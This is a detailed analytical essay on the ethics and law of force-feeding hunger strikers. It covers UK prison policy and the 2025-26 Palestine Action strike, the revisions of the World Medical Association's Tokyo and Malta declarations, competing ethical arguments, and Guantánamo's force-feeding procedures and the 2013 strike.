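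That procedure was the Prison Safety Policy Framework, which took effect in January 2025 and replaced instructions from 2012. Timpson (2025) sets out its requirements in *Palestine Action Protestors*, a letter to the Green MP Ellie Chowns dated 23 December. Staff must notify healthcare workers when a prisoner refuses food, make regular welfare checks and record what they do. They must also make every effort to find out why the prisoner is refusing and address the reasons. The National Health Service (NHS) provides the medical care, to the same standard as for the general public. Timpson adds that prisons deal with hundreds of food refusals a year.

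Those rules make it possible to test the objection that leaving a striker unfed can turn into neglect. A prisoner who refuses food has not refused an ambulance, blood tests, vitamins, a private conversation with a doctor or a visit from her mother. *Robb* protects her refusal of food but does not excuse staff who withhold any of these. If staff did delay an ambulance, they failed in a duty that has nothing to do with force-feeding. Handcuffs are less clear-cut, because hospitals do treat prisoners whom officers have good reason to restrain, but chaining a prisoner becomes harder to justify as she grows weaker. This part of the objection depends entirely on the facts, most of which an independent doctor with access to the records could establish.

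The charge that the grievance was neglected is harder to assess. A wing officer can fix a complaint about food or post, but cannot grant bail, which is for judges, or lift a ban on an organisation. The duty to address a striker's reasons is therefore least useful in the most political strikes. Ministers could have met the strikers' representatives without conceding anything, but declined to. Hansard's *Prisoners for Palestine* (2026) records that one peer defended that stance in the Lords on 2 February 2026, on the ground that giving way to hunger strikers would make prisons unmanageable. With hundreds of food refusals a year, that is a reasonable argument against concessions, but a much weaker one against a meeting.

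A further objection is that the state should not keep detaining someone who is dying from a hunger strike. Isa Muaza, an immigration detainee who had refused food for about three months in 2013, made this argument. Mental Health Law Online's *R (Muaza) v SSHD* (2013) describes the issue as whether his continued detention breached the rights to life and to freedom from inhuman treatment. The High Court and the Court of Appeal ruled against him. Since Muaza had capacity and could have accepted treatment, his starvation did not oblige the government to release him. Parliament in McKenna's time had been more lenient towards suffragettes in the same condition, though it expected them to return to prison.

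In the February exchange, no peer called for force-feeding. Lord Hain, a former Northern Ireland Secretary, asked for independent medical oversight and warned that ministers would never be forgiven if a political hunger striker died. Another peer said there was no clear statutory guidance and asked what legally sound framework governors and doctors had when a striker was at imminent risk of death. The minister answered that he had spent a great deal of time making sure staff followed the existing policies, and that they had done so. He didn't say what those policies required when a striker was that close to death.

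Lawyers for the strikers had already threatened to take the government to court. In a formal letter shortly before Christmas, they accused the Justice Secretary, David Lammy, of abandoning the framework and asked for a meeting about their clients' health. Claims of this kind concern whether staff followed the government's own policy on prisoners who refuse food, including when they called for help and how they treated the prisoner once it came. They do not challenge *Robb*.

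## The Tokyo and Malta declarations of the World Medical Association

In the Declaration of Malta, the World Medical Association (WMA) tells doctors not to force-feed competent prisoners. British ministers stopped expecting prisoners to be force-fed 17 years before the WMA adopted the declaration, and *Robb* rests on English case law. *Jailed UK Pro-Palestine Hunger Strikers Are at Imminent Risk of Death*, published by Truthout in January 2026, in the eleventh week of the British strike, nevertheless reported that Britain follows the declaration. Elsewhere, doctors and prison health services do rely on Malta and on the older Declaration of Tokyo.

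### Guidance without legal force

The Association is a federation of national medical bodies. Doctors from 27 countries held its first assembly in Paris in September 1947 to protect the profession's independence after the abuses of the war. Its latest president said in an inaugural speech that it now has 117 member bodies representing more than 10 million doctors (World Medical Association, 2026).

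The World Medical Association's declarations are not legally binding. Governments do not sign them, and Reyes classes them as "soft law". Some states have refused to follow the Declaration of Malta because it is not part of any treaty they have signed. Reyes thinks this objection is misplaced, because the Association writes ethical guidance for doctors, not treaties.

The declarations take effect through other bodies. The World Health Organization refers prison doctors to the Malta declaration, according to *Malpractice Claims and Ethical Issues in Prison Health Care*. The Italian prison medical centre described in *Redesigning Prison Healthcare* uses the declaration together with a 2017 statute on informed refusal. The statute protects the refusal, and the declaration supplies clinical detail. A doctor whose national law permits or orders force-feeding has much less support. In Israel, legislation,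 professional guidelines and ethics committees allow force-feeding despite the declarations' prohibition, according to *Using Ethics Committees to Justify Force-Feeding Political Prisoners in Israel* (Lederman and Essex, 2023).

The Association can do little to a government that ignores it. In a resolution, the World Medical Association (2011) called for a mechanism to monitor whether states were complying with the Declaration of Tokyo, and it was still calling for one when it reaffirmed the resolution in 2021. Mostly it writes letters and issues press releases. The *Activity Report to the 232nd WMA Council Session* (2026) lists letters to the governments of Hungary, Israel, Iran and Syria over a few months. The Hungarian letter, about the independence of the country's medical chamber, led to a meeting with ministers. But a prison doctor ordered to force-feed someone needs help sooner than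 that, and Reyes says only a strong national association can provide it.

### The Tokyo rule of 1975

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Tokyo* (1975) is mainly about torture. It forbids doctors to take part in torture, supply the means for it or be present while it happens. Article 5 deals with prisoners who refuse food.

The Declaration of Tokyo's article on force-feeding applies to a prisoner who refuses nourishment and whom the doctor considers capable of an "unimpaired and rational" judgment about the consequences. The prisoner therefore has to understand that fasting will damage and may kill him, but he does not need a good cause or a sensible plan for winning. The refusal must also be voluntary, a condition mentioned only in passing. If these conditions are met, the doctor must not feed him artificially. At least one other independent doctor should confirm the decision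 about capacity, and the first doctor must explain to the prisoner what will happen if he continues.

The rule resembles Roy Jenkins's procedure of the year before, but Jenkins left prison doctors the power to feed a competent striker, and the Declaration of Tokyo forbids them to use it. Read literally, the article also closes the gap that Alan Beith had pointed out in the British safeguard, because a second doctor must agree even when the first finds that a striker lacks capacity and may therefore be fed.

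Reyes explains why a text against torture contained this rule, citing a 2002 interview with André Wynen, a former secretary general of the Association. The drafters were thinking of prisoners who were being tortured and could protest only by refusing food. A doctor who fed such a prisoner would restore his strength so that the torture could continue.

Because the rule against force-feeding comes from a declaration on torture, a state that denies practising torture can claim that the rule was never meant for its prisons. The wording doesn't support this, because article 5 refers to any prisoner who refuses nourishment and doesn't mention how the prison treats him.

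The article had two defects. Reyes says the drafters wrote "artificially" when they meant "forcibly", so the article appeared to forbid tube feeding even for a striker who wanted it. The drafters also did not specify what a doctor should do once the striker could no longer form any judgment. Prison doctors in Northern Ireland had only this text to guide them in 1981.

Later revisions renumbered the article but changed its content little. It became article 6 after the World Medical Association added material on interrogation, and article 8 in 2016, when the association inserted a reference to the Declaration of Malta. Because the Declaration of Malta covers prisons, jails and immigration detention generally, the reference makes it even harder to limit the rule to victims of torture.

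### Malta in 1991 and 2006

Hunger strikes in Africa and Asia during the 1980s persuaded the Association that doctors needed a separate text on them. It adopted the first Declaration of Malta in 1991 and lightly edited it in 1992. In the declaration, the World Medical Association (1991) described two duties, to preserve life and to respect the patient's decisions, and acknowledged that they conflict when a striker who has refused resuscitation falls into a coma.

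The 1991 Malta declaration required a competent hunger striker's consent for any treatment but did not explicitly ban force-feeding. Reyes attributes this omission to timing, since the practice had almost disappeared from politics after two deaths in the Middle East in the early 1980s.

Once the striker became confused or unconscious, the doctor was "free to make the decision" about further treatment in the patient's best interest. The doctor had to take into account the decision he had reached while caring for the patient, which most naturally means his own earlier decision, not the striker's. He could therefore consider a clear written refusal and still overrule it.

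The striker's main protection came before he lost consciousness. The doctor had to tell him plainly whether he would accept a refusal of feeding once the striker was in a coma, and if the doctor would not, the striker was entitled to another. A prisoner had to go through the prison doctor to change doctors, and in a prison with only one doctor the entitlement was probably of very little use. The Association also did not address what should happen if a doctor revived a striker who then resumed the fast, so the cycle could in principle repeat indefinitely.

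The return of force-feeding, notably at the American camp at Guantánamo Bay, led the Association to rewrite the Malta declaration at its assembly in South Africa in October 2006. In the press release *WMA condemns all forced feeding*, its secretary general, Otmar Kloiber, called the change a clarification. He said people had wrongly read the old text as allowing doctors to force-feed a patient in his best interests despite his stated wishes, a reading that contradicted the Tokyo declaration. His account is fair for competent strikers, but the 1991 text did let a doctor override a clear refusal once the striker was unconscious, so on that point the Association was changing its position.

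Under the 2006 text, force-feeding is never ethically acceptable, even when the doctor means to help. The World Medical Association called feeding that involves threats, force or restraints inhuman and degrading treatment. It also condemned force-feeding some detainees to frighten others into eating. According to Reyes, the working group concluded that autonomy outweighed the duty to do good in these cases because a hunger strike is a last resort for people already under coercion.

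Under the new rule, advance refusals "demand respect" if the striker made them voluntarily while competent. An informed and voluntary refusal generally lapsed only if the situation had changed radically since the striker lost competence. The Association gave no example, but a government might grant the striker's demand while the striker is in a coma. Doctors could also set aside a refusal that they thought the striker had made under duress. If the striker then recovered and still wanted to fast, doctors had to respect that decision, and the Association accepted that a determined striker might die.

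### The changes of 2017

The Association revised the Declaration of Malta again in Chicago in October 2017. Most of the changes are only a few words long, but they make the declaration harder to evade.

| Point | 2006 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| Forced feeding against an informed, voluntary refusal | Unjustifiable | Also unjustifiable to instruct or assist it |
| Consent to artificial feeding | Explicit or implied | Explicit or "necessarily implied" |
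| Voluntary advance refusals | "Demand respect" | "Must be followed" |
| Overriding an advance refusal | Doctors may consider it justifiable, for example after duress | Only "rarely and exceptionally", and the doctor must be ready to justify it to regulators |
| Physical restraint | Condemned when it accompanies feeding | Handcuffs, isolation or tying to a bed because of the strike also unacceptable |
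| Rectal hydration | Not mentioned | Never acceptable as treatment for a fasting patient |

The words about instructing and assisting matter because force-feeding usually involves more than one person. One doctor can sign the order while another places the tube, and without these words each could claim the other was responsible. The change to the wording on implied consent makes it harder for officials to claim that a prisoner has tacitly agreed.

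In the same revision, the World Medical Association adopted the broad definition of forced feeding, which includes tube-feeding a competent striker who refuses it but does not struggle.

The rule on restraint is easier to evade because it covers only restraint due to the hunger strike. An officer who handcuffs a weak striker to a hospital bed can say he is preventing an escape.

The World Medical Association's latest assembly, in Rotterdam from 7 to 10 October 2026, does not appear to have changed the 2016 text of Tokyo or the 2017 text of Malta. Bundesärztekammer's *Weltärztebund bekräftigt Schutz der medizinischen Neutralität in bewaffneten Konflikten* (2026), a press release from the German medical association, lists new texts on medical neutrality, false health information, health care in the West Bank and childhood vaccination. The list is incomplete, but the World Medical Association's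 activity report that spring mentioned only one ethics declaration under revision, the Declaration of Taipei on health databases.

The new Declaration of Rotterdam on medical neutrality bears on dual loyalty. According to ICT&health's *WMA vraagt betere bescherming van zorgverlening* (2026), a Dutch report, it places doctors' ethical duties above national, political or military loyalty. It also requires medical associations to speak out about violations in their own countries and support colleagues who suffer reprisals. The declaration deals with armed conflict and other violence, so it should help a doctor in a military camp more than one in an ordinary prison. The World Medical Association's rules for those situations also list forced feeding, along with trafficking in people and organs, among the abuses in which doctors must never take part.

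### How a doctor would apply the 2017 text

The paragraphs of the 2017 text are not in the order in which a doctor would need them. Rearranged, and with Tokyo's second opinion added, they give this procedure:

1. When the strike begins, see the prisoner alone, examine him, and establish whether he has capacity and is fasting by his own choice. Explain the effects of the fast and ask him what he has understood. If you could not in conscience respect his refusal, tell him now and refer him to a doctor who can.
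2. Ask him every day whether he wants to continue and what he wants done when he can no longer communicate. Find out whether he would go on until death. Write the answers down.
3. While he has capacity, feed him by tube or drip only with his agreement. Have an independent doctor confirm your view of his capacity. Go on treating infections and pain, whatever else he refuses.
4. After he loses capacity, follow any advance refusal that he made freely and with the facts, unless the situation has since changed radically.
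5. If you seriously doubt that he made the refusal freely, treat it with great caution. You may exceptionally override it, but be prepared to defend that decision.
6. If he left no instructions, act in his best interests, which include his values and anything he said earlier about his wishes.
7. If he recovers and still wants to fast, respect that decision.

In an invented case, Tomas, a healthy 30-year-old prisoner, stops eating along with 11 others on his wing to demand an end to their solitary confinement. On day 35 he is weak and dizzy but understands his position, and two doctors agree that he has capacity. He accepts thiamine and antibiotics for a chest infection but refuses a feeding tube. The governor, worried about a death on the wing, tells the prison doctor to feed him. Under the declarations, the doctor must refuse and may not pass the job to a nurse. She can tell Tomas frankly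 that he risks brain damage, but she can't make the antibiotics conditional on his eating.

Suppose Tomas, a prisoner on hunger strike against his solitary confinement, loses consciousness on day 58. On day 20, alone with the doctor, he wrote that he did not want to be fed even if he fell into a coma, and he confirmed this every day until day 57. If the prison has conceded nothing, the doctor must follow his refusal, and Tomas will probably die within days. If the governor ends the solitary confinement on day 59, the doctor has good grounds for feeding him, because Tomas now has what he refused food to obtain. A promise to review the policy is harder to classify, because the Declaration of Malta gives no guidance on how much of a demand the custodian must grant before the situation has changed radically.

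Now suppose Tomas's file is different when he reaches day 58. His written refusal uses the same sentences as those of the other 11 men and is in someone else's handwriting. On day 40 he asked a nurse whether the others would find out if he ate. No doctor ever saw him alone. The doctor therefore has serious reason to doubt that the refusal was his own, and she may feed him to save his life. When he wakes, she must ask him in private what he wants. If he says he meant the refusal and intends to continue, she must accept his answer.

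If the doctor had learned of the pressure on day 40, while Tomas was still competent, the Malta declaration would still not have let her force-feed him. A decision made under peer pressure lacks "moral force", but the ban on feeding a competent person against his will has no exception for pressure. She would have had to get him away from the pressure instead. The 1991 text suggested separating strikers from one another for this purpose. Since 2017 a prison cannot isolate someone for being on strike, so she would have had to protect him in a way he didn't experience as punishment.

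### Arguments against the rule

George Annas, Leonard Glantz and a colleague at Boston University wrote in an article reposted by the campaign site World Can't Wait (2013) that nobody seriously disputes that force-feeding competent hunger strikers violates medical ethics. But in a survey of more than 1,200 Norwegian doctors by Bringedal and colleagues, 76 per cent considered the force-feeding of a hunger striker a dilemma, as the Medical Independent (2018) reported. A doctor can accept the rule against force-feeding and still find a case difficult, but most of those surveyed evidently saw some reason to force-feed.

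The main consideration for doctors is the patient's life. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes* (2017), an article in the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*, contrasts the Declaration of Malta, which prohibits force-feeding even when nothing else will save the striker, with the European Court of Human Rights, which has accepted life-saving force-feeding as compatible with the state's duty to protect life. Defenders of the declaration reply that doctors outside prison already let competent patients refuse life-saving treatment. The World Medical Association adds that prison doctors have the same obligations to their patients as other doctors.

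I think the best argument for force-feeding is that hunger strikers differ from other patients who refuse treatment. Someone who refuses an operation usually doesn't want the operation, whereas a hunger striker would eat if the custodian gave way, and normally hopes to live. A doctor who feeds him therefore preserves something he values and takes away only his bargaining power. But I think the argument fails, because the doctor has to decide that the striker values his life more than his demand, and force that decision on someone who has considered the choice and decided otherwise. Feeding him also settles the dispute in favour of the doctor's employer.

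In *On the Force-Feeding of Prisoners on Hunger Strike*, Bendtsen (2019) argues that it is inadequate to frame the question as autonomy against a duty to protect. She looks instead at the prisoner's intent. If he is fasting to raise awareness and communicate with others, his strike is a form of speech, which the American constitution protects even in prison. This explains why force-feeding silences a striker as well as invading his body. But it protects a prisoner with an audience better than one who fasts quietly over a private grievance, and it offers little help once either is in a coma. The Declaration of Malta covers both prisoners because it relies on consent.

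Wesley J. Smith, writing in National Review, objects that a striker who is willing to die for a political aim is committing political suicide, and that calling it something else makes no practical difference. Smith is partly right. Reyes's distinction between wanting death and accepting it is real, but it can be very hard to detect in a man on day 60 of a strike, and a doctor should not have to base a life-or-death decision on it. The rule depends instead on whether the striker has capacity, and under Malta too, a suicidal depression that distorts his judgment is a reason to treat him.

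The judge in Ian Brady's case was troubled by the inconsistency between preventing a hanging and allowing starvation. Part of the reason for the difference is that an officer who finds a prisoner hanging has seconds to act and cannot know whether the man is psychotic, whereas a fast gives doctors weeks to find out. But staff would also cut down a prisoner whom two psychiatrists had just found competent. To explain that case, defenders of the Malta declaration have to distinguish between interrupting an act and forcing a tube into someone's body. I think the distinction is sound, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks the state's duty is just to keep prisoners alive.

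Smith also objects to what a doctor told him in a BBC debate, that physicians at Guantánamo should relieve strikers' discomfort and help them continue without harm to their health. Smith called that political activism. He has a point if the doctor's purpose is to prolong the protest. The Malta declaration's guidance is narrower. It is that doctors should explain how to limit the damage, for example by taking thiamine. A doctor who withheld this advice to shorten the strike would be using the threat of brain damage to pressure a patient.

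### Peer pressure and voluntary refusal

There is better evidence for the objection about voluntariness. Reyes says that in the Turkish strikes from the late 1990s to 2002, which were often collective, it was not always clear whether the strikers had volunteered or a hierarchy among the prisoners had put them forward. A prisoner put forward in this way may want a doctor to save him but be afraid to ask. A stronger version of the objection is that custody itself makes people too vulnerable to decide freely to refuse food.

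The stronger version is too broad. If prison invalidates a refusal of food, it also invalidates a prisoner's consent to surgery and his agreement to end the strike after a week of visits from the governor. Officials who doubt a striker's freedom only when he refuses are not worried about his freedom. Force-feeding also adds pressure from staff without removing the pressure other prisoners put on him, since he returns to the same wing afterwards.

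The Declaration of Malta's precautions against ordinary peer pressure are sensible in principle. The doctor sees the striker alone, with an interpreter independent of the authorities if necessary, and asks about the striker's wishes again every day. The Association lists fellow prisoners, families and the authorities as possible sources of coercion. But these precautions require time, privacy and a doctor the striker trusts, and the prisons with the most serious hunger strikes often lack all three. The objection that a refusal may be coerced therefore partly holds for unconscious strikers, and the Association concedes this by letting doctors override a refusal they believe was made under pressure. In a doubtful case, a single rescue may impose an unwanted intervention on a willing striker, but a doctor who lets an unwilling striker die cannot correct the mistake.

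### Public interest and conscience

Governments have their own reasons for preventing a death. It may cause unrest, embarrass them or create a martyr, and giving way may encourage further strikes. Officials and commentators who call hunger strikes blackmail make this argument. Under the Declaration of Malta, doctors may not use medical interventions for non-medical reasons. In the article that World Can't Wait reposted, Annas, Glantz and their colleague describe force-feeding as a decision about running a prison, and as aggravated assault when the patient is competent.

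The public interest may still matter, but this reply shows that a doctor is the wrong person to enforce it. In theory a government could train guards to do the feeding, but Reyes notes that force-feeding on orders from above cannot happen without physicians, and the dangers of putting a tube into a struggling person explain why. If doctors refuse, the government can still negotiate, transfer the prisoner or release him to prevent a death.

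The Association has always allowed doctors who cannot in conscience let a patient starve to withdraw, but it has changed who must find the replacement. In 1991 the striker was entitled to another doctor. The 2006 text told the objecting doctor to refer the striker to one, and since 2017 the doctor "must be sure" to do so. A doctor who believes that letting the striker die is gravely wrong may feel that a referral merely arranges for someone else to do it. But conscience normally excuses people from taking part in an act without entitling them to force something on another person. On that basis the Declaration of Malta is right to let the doctor withdraw, and its only mistake is to assume that a willing colleague is available. A remote prison may have none, and because the ban on force-feeding still applies there, the objecting doctor has to either stay and respect the refusal or leave the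 striker without care.

Doctors who refuse on grounds of conscience to force-feed need a different kind of support. Boston University's *BU Professors Call on Physicians to Speak Out against Unethical Force-Feeding* (2013) reports that Annas and his colleagues urged physicians to back military doctors who refused to take part at Guantánamo. The Association promises support in both declarations, but it cannot reinstate a doctor who loses his job.

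### What doctors still decide

The ban on force-feeding is absolute only for strikers whom a doctor considers competent. *Forced to Live* cites research showing that acceptance of force-feeding often depends on whether psychiatrists judge a striker rational enough to understand the consequences. A doctor under pressure from a governor can therefore find that a striker lacks capacity and force-feed him without breaching the wording of either declaration. The main safeguard against this is the Tokyo declaration's provision for a second opinion from an independent doctor. However, the Association does not define "independent", and the second opinion offers little protection if both doctors work for the same prison service.

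Doctors have more freedom after the striker collapses. They decide whether his refusal was voluntary and whether circumstances have changed radically. If nobody knows what he wanted, they decide whether to feed him, without interference from third parties. Some also go by what they think the striker really intends. Reyes describes strikers who loudly insisted that they would fast to the end. The doctors treating them were convinced that the strikers did not want to die, and were prepared to resuscitate them. In several cases the strikers got what they wanted and started eating, so nobody found out whether the doctors were right.

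A conviction of that kind would now be a weak basis for overriding a written refusal, since a regulator could ask what evidence the doctor had. It carries more weight when the file contains no statement of the striker's wishes. Doctors therefore have an incentive not to ask a striker whether he would want to be fed in a coma, because they are freer to feed him if he hasn't answered. The 2017 text tries to prevent this by requiring doctors to ask every day and record the answer. A prisoner who doesn't trust the prison doctor to record his answer can give a signed copy to his lawyer.

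## Guantánamo Bay from 2002 to the present

The Declaration of Malta relies on a hunger striker being able to see a doctor he trusts. Detainees at Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba where the military has held terrorism suspects since January 2002, have normally seen only military doctors, and the camp commander has decided whether to force-feed them. Most were never charged with a crime, so they had no sentence and no release date.

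### From scattered fasts to the restraint chair

Detainees began refusing food almost as soon as the camp opened. Annas (2006), in *Hunger Strikes at Guantanamo*, does not count the first fasts as hunger strikes, because the men were reacting to guards' treatment of particular prisoners and had no wider demand. The protests of 2005 were much larger. Annas reports 131 strikers on 11 September and 84 at the end of the year, and says as many as 200 men had fasted at once.

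The camp already had rules for force-feeding hunger strikers before the September count. It issued its first written procedure in 2003 and revised it in 2005, according to Common Dreams (2013), an American news site. The revised text, excerpted in the Guantánamo Testimonials Project's *Hunger Strike Standard Operating Procedure, August 11, 2005*, required the head of the detainee hospital to protect strikers' health by every available means, including giving them drips and feeding tubes without their consent. The camp commander had to approve force-feeding in writing and inform his superiors.

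During the 2005 strike, staff left feeding tubes in place for longer periods. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Dhiab et al v. Bush et al* (2014) records the government's evidence of the problems this caused. Detainees used the tubes to empty their stomachs and attacked medical staff. One man bit his tube in half, and doctors had to retrieve the rest from his stomach with an endoscope.

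In January 2006 the camp began strapping hunger strikers into restraint chairs to force-feed them. The chair's inventor, a former sheriff, called it a "padded cell on wheels", and his company shipped 25 to Guantánamo. Guards strapped down the detainee's hands, feet, torso and head, and staff passed a feeding tube through his nose. They kept him in the chair afterwards for observation.

Annas reproduces a preprinted note that doctors signed for force-feedings. It stated that the detainee would stay in restraints until the feeding and 60 to 120 minutes of observation were over, and that he understood he could avoid this by eating. In the records of Yousif Al-Shehri, aged 20, the same entry appears twice a day for eight days. He then ended his strike, and the records describe him as "compliant".

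By 22 February 2006 the camp was reportedly force-feeding only three men in the chairs, and the number was still three in June. That figure excludes strikers who were not being tube-fed, whereas the 84 in December included everyone on strike, so it is unclear exactly how far the number of strikers fell. Annas nevertheless concludes that the camp succeeded in using the chair to break the strike.

### What the fall suggests about motive

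The restraint chair deterred men from continuing the hunger strike. The men on tubes in December 2005 were already receiving food, and the chair made feeding more reliable because a man in straps could not easily vomit it up. That medical benefit doesn't explain why men who had been fasting for months started to eat. They may have decided that the strike was pointless if nobody could lose weight, or they may have found two sessions a day in the chair unbearable.

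Commanders could have foreseen this effect without wanting it. They told the courts that they had adopted the chair to protect staff from assault, after detainees resisted gentler methods. However, some direct evidence suggests that they wanted to end the strike. Reprieve, a British legal charity that represented detainees, cites remarks that General Bantz Craddock made to the New York Times in February 2006 in its *Report on Torturous Methods Used to Force Feed Guantanamo Bay Prisoners* (2014). Craddock headed Southern Command, which oversaw the camp, and had reviewed the use of the chairs. According to the report, he wanted to convince detainees that a hunger strike was not "convenient". Reprieve takes this as an admission that he meant the feeding to hurt, but the one word it quotes supports only an intention to make striking unpleasant.

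Annas thinks the main purpose was punishment. He argues that anyone who has to be tied down is almost certainly strong enough to be in little danger from his fast. But a starved man may still have the strength to pull out a tube. Annas is more persuasive about the observation period, when detainees had to urinate and defecate on themselves. This wasn't necessary to prevent vomiting, even if restraint might have been.

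Commanders probably wanted both safer feeding and fewer strikers. The second aim is not medical, and later in 2006 the Malta declaration explicitly condemned force-feeding used to intimidate other strikers.

### The strike of 2013

The largest strike began on 6 February 2013, according to detainees' lawyers, after guards searched Qur'ans and confiscated blankets, books and family photographs. Earlier strikes had mostly concerned harsh conditions, but this one became a protest against indefinite detention, and the men taking part had lost hope of release, according to Public Citizen's *Force-Feeding Guantanamo Prisoners Draws Scrutiny from Medical Community*. A government review had already cleared many of them to leave.

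The military released daily counts, which the Guantánamo Testimonials Project's *The 2013 Guantánamo Bay Hunger Strike* compiled. Those for six dates show the course of the strike:

| Date in 2013 | Hunger strikers | Approved for tube feeding |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 14 | 8 |
| 12 April | 43 | 11 |
| 27 April | 100 | 20 |
| 10 July | 106 | 45 |
| 16 July | 80 | 46 |
| 24 September | 19 | 18 |

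At the peak, 106 of 166 detainees were on strike. The official counts for the early weeks are probably too low, because lawyers said that most detainees had joined when the military was still reporting 14 strikers. The military counted a detainee only when he met its own definition of a hunger striker.

The 2013 strike grew for months even though the camp was using the same chairs as in 2006. When the strike shrank in July, the men who were not on tubes left first. From 10 to 16 July the total fell by 26 while the number approved for tube feeding rose by one, and by late September almost every remaining striker was on the tube-feeding list. The chair may deter a man who is wavering, but it did not stop a determined group, and the feeding kept those men alive to continue their protest.

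The strike had some political success. In a speech, President Barack Obama renewed his promise to close the camp. According to Just Security, an American law site, he also criticised the force-feeding, although he was commander-in-chief of the people doing it. Reprieve credits the strike with putting closure back on the agenda and lists 11 releases in the three months to January 2014.

In December 2013, Southern Command ordered the camp to stop publishing counts of hunger strikers. Commander John Filostrat, a camp spokesman, told VICE News that the strikers wanted attention and "we're not going to help them do that". Citing what detainees had told their lawyers, Reprieve reported on 11 January 2014 that 33 men were on strike and staff were force-feeding 16 of them. If those figures were right, the strike had grown again since September, but outsiders could no longer check them against official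 counts.

### The March 2013 procedure, step by step

A new 30-page operating procedure for hunger strikes took effect on 5 March 2013, and Al Jazeera published it in May. Common Dreams quotes a passage in which the military compares its medical response to hunger strikers with battlefield tactics that must change during a conflict. The Guantánamo Testimonials Project's *Testimony of Hunger Strike Standard Operating Procedure, March 5, 2013* excerpts the main instructions.

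As a first step, staff classified a detainee as a hunger striker if he said he intended to refuse meals and then either missed nine in a row or fell below 85 per cent of his ideal weight. Nine meals is three days, the same period as in the Swiss clinical definition. This classification led to monitoring, not feeding, and a doctor could follow it without difficulty. But neither meals nor weight shows whether a man has capacity or is fasting by his own choice, which the Malta declaration requires the doctor to establish in private at the start. Defense Department instructions from 2006 called for a medical and mental health evaluation before involuntary treatment, but according to Annas, they still permitted force-feeding detainees who were found competent.

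Medical staff then had to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain consent to treatment. If they failed, they were to proceed without consent, using whatever procedures would preserve health and life. Detainees therefore could not prevent feeding by refusing it, whereas the Malta declaration forbids force-feeding a detainee who competently refuses. Because staff were to preserve health as well as life, they could also intervene before a detainee was close to death.

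Medical staff force-fed a detainee after a doctor judged that the fast threatened his life or health and the commander of the task force running the camp authorised the feeding. The commander's authority followed from a policy that the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had described in 2005. Asked whether he approved of force-feeding at Guantánamo, Rumsfeld said that he was not a doctor and that "the responsible people are the combatant commanders". Under the declaration, an officer's order cannot override a competent patient's refusal.

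The commander had to inform Southern Command immediately, and its head notified the Joint Staff and the Defense Department. This made it harder for the camp to act on its own, but it did little for the detainee because nobody in that chain examined him. It did not replace the independent second opinion that the Declaration of Tokyo calls for.

Staff offered the detainee a last chance to eat a meal or drink a supplement. If he declined, guards strapped him into the restraint chair on an order signed by a medical provider. Staff lubricated the tube, which was 10 or 12 French (3.3 or 4 millimetres wide), and offered an anaesthetic gel, and an interpreter passed on instructions. If the detainee moved his head, a guard standing behind him held it still. Much of this is ordinary nursing technique, and it matters to a man who is tube-fed through the nose twice a day. The Malta declaration classes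 feeding under restraint as inhuman and degrading treatment, regardless of how skilfully it is done.

Under the procedure, a feed could take 20 to 30 minutes. Guards then moved the detainee to a "dry cell" with the water turned off and watched him for 45 to 60 minutes. If he vomited or tried to, he spent the whole observation period at future feedings in the chair instead of the dry cell. His total time in the chair was not supposed to exceed two hours. Observation has a medical purpose, since feed that comes back up can enter the lungs, but here it also enforced the decision to feed.

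For mass strikes, the procedure called it vital to isolate strikers from one another "to prevent them from achieving solidarity". The Malta declaration did not yet forbid this in 2013, and its 1991 text had suggested separating strikers to protect each man from pressure by the others. A doctor who separates strikers for that reason has to accept a man's decision if he says, when alone, that he wants to continue. At Guantánamo, his decision did not affect whether he was force-fed, so separation could only weaken the protest.

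The camp changed its procedure twice more that year. The December version was called "Medical Management of Detainees With Weight Loss". VICE News, which obtained a redacted copy, reported that it referred to "long-term non-religious fasts" and did not contain the term "hunger strike". The senior medical officer and the commander of the medical group now had to agree that feeding was necessary before asking the camp commander for written approval. This made the order of decisions clearer, though all three were still military officers.

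Other changes removed protections. According to a court memorandum summarised in emptywheel's *DOD Reasserts Its Right to Force Feed* (2014), the revisions deleted the limits on feeding speed, replaced daily weighing with weekly weighing, and moved the rules for the chair into a separate document that the government withheld. Ahmed Rabbani, a Pakistani detainee, told Reprieve that staff stopped feeding him when he reached 111.5 pounds (about 51 kilograms), waited ten days until he was down to 105, then resumed. He also said that the camp sent new strikers to its harshest punishment block for several days. His account is uncorroborated, but the secrecy of the rules made it difficult to check.

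### The Defense Department's case and the replies

The Defense Department's first reason for force-feeding was that it had to keep detainees alive. William Winkenwerder, its most senior civilian doctor, asked in 2006 whether one should allow a person to commit suicide or take steps to preserve his life. This reason is especially strong for detainees whom the government had agreed to release, because a man who starves to death while waiting to be released loses far more than his protest could have gained. A custodian that controls every part of a man's life also has a stronger duty towards him than a hospital has towards a patient who can leave.

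The second reason was to keep order. Deaths might provoke unrest in the camp, and officials feared that enemies of the United States would use them as propaganda. Third, the department said it was doing only what federal prisons did, and American courts had usually allowed it. Annas himself had written in 1982 that force-feeding was probably one of the most benign ways of restricting a prisoner's rights. By 2006 he had changed his mind and admitted that he had grossly underestimated the pain and medical complications.

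Major General Jay Hood, the camp's commander, undermined the comparison with suicide in 2005 when he told visiting doctors that the detainees were protesting and were not suicidal. Annas, Sondra Crosby and Leonard Glantz discussed this point in 2013 in "Guantanamo Bay: A Medical Ethics–free Zone?", the *New England Journal of Medicine* article that World Can't Wait reposted. They also argued that military doctors have the same ethical duties as civilian ones.

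Annas responded to the argument about order by pointing to the three detainees who hanged themselves in June 2006. All three had been on hunger strike at some point, and guards had repeatedly put at least one in the restraint chair. If the aim was to avoid deaths that enemies could exploit, force-feeding had not achieved it. This doesn't show that force-feeding caused the suicides, or that deaths from starvation would have done no further damage.

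Force-feeding at Guantánamo differed in its details from federal prison practice. Under the federal rules, as Annas describes them, only a physician, not the warden, may order treatment. Prisoners receive a medical evaluation after three days without food, and force-feeding generally begins weeks or months later. Federal prisoners also have access to lawyers, courts and independent doctors. After watching the procedure at Guantánamo in 2013, Senator Dianne Feinstein told the Defense Secretary that it was out of step with federal prison practice.

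Two expert panels also condemned the practice that year. A task force of the Constitution Project, a bipartisan legal group in Washington, called it a form of abuse that had to end and recommended following the Malta declaration. The other panel, organised by the Institute on Medicine as a Profession and the Open Society Foundations, called the doctors involved "agents of a coercive and counter-therapeutic procedure".

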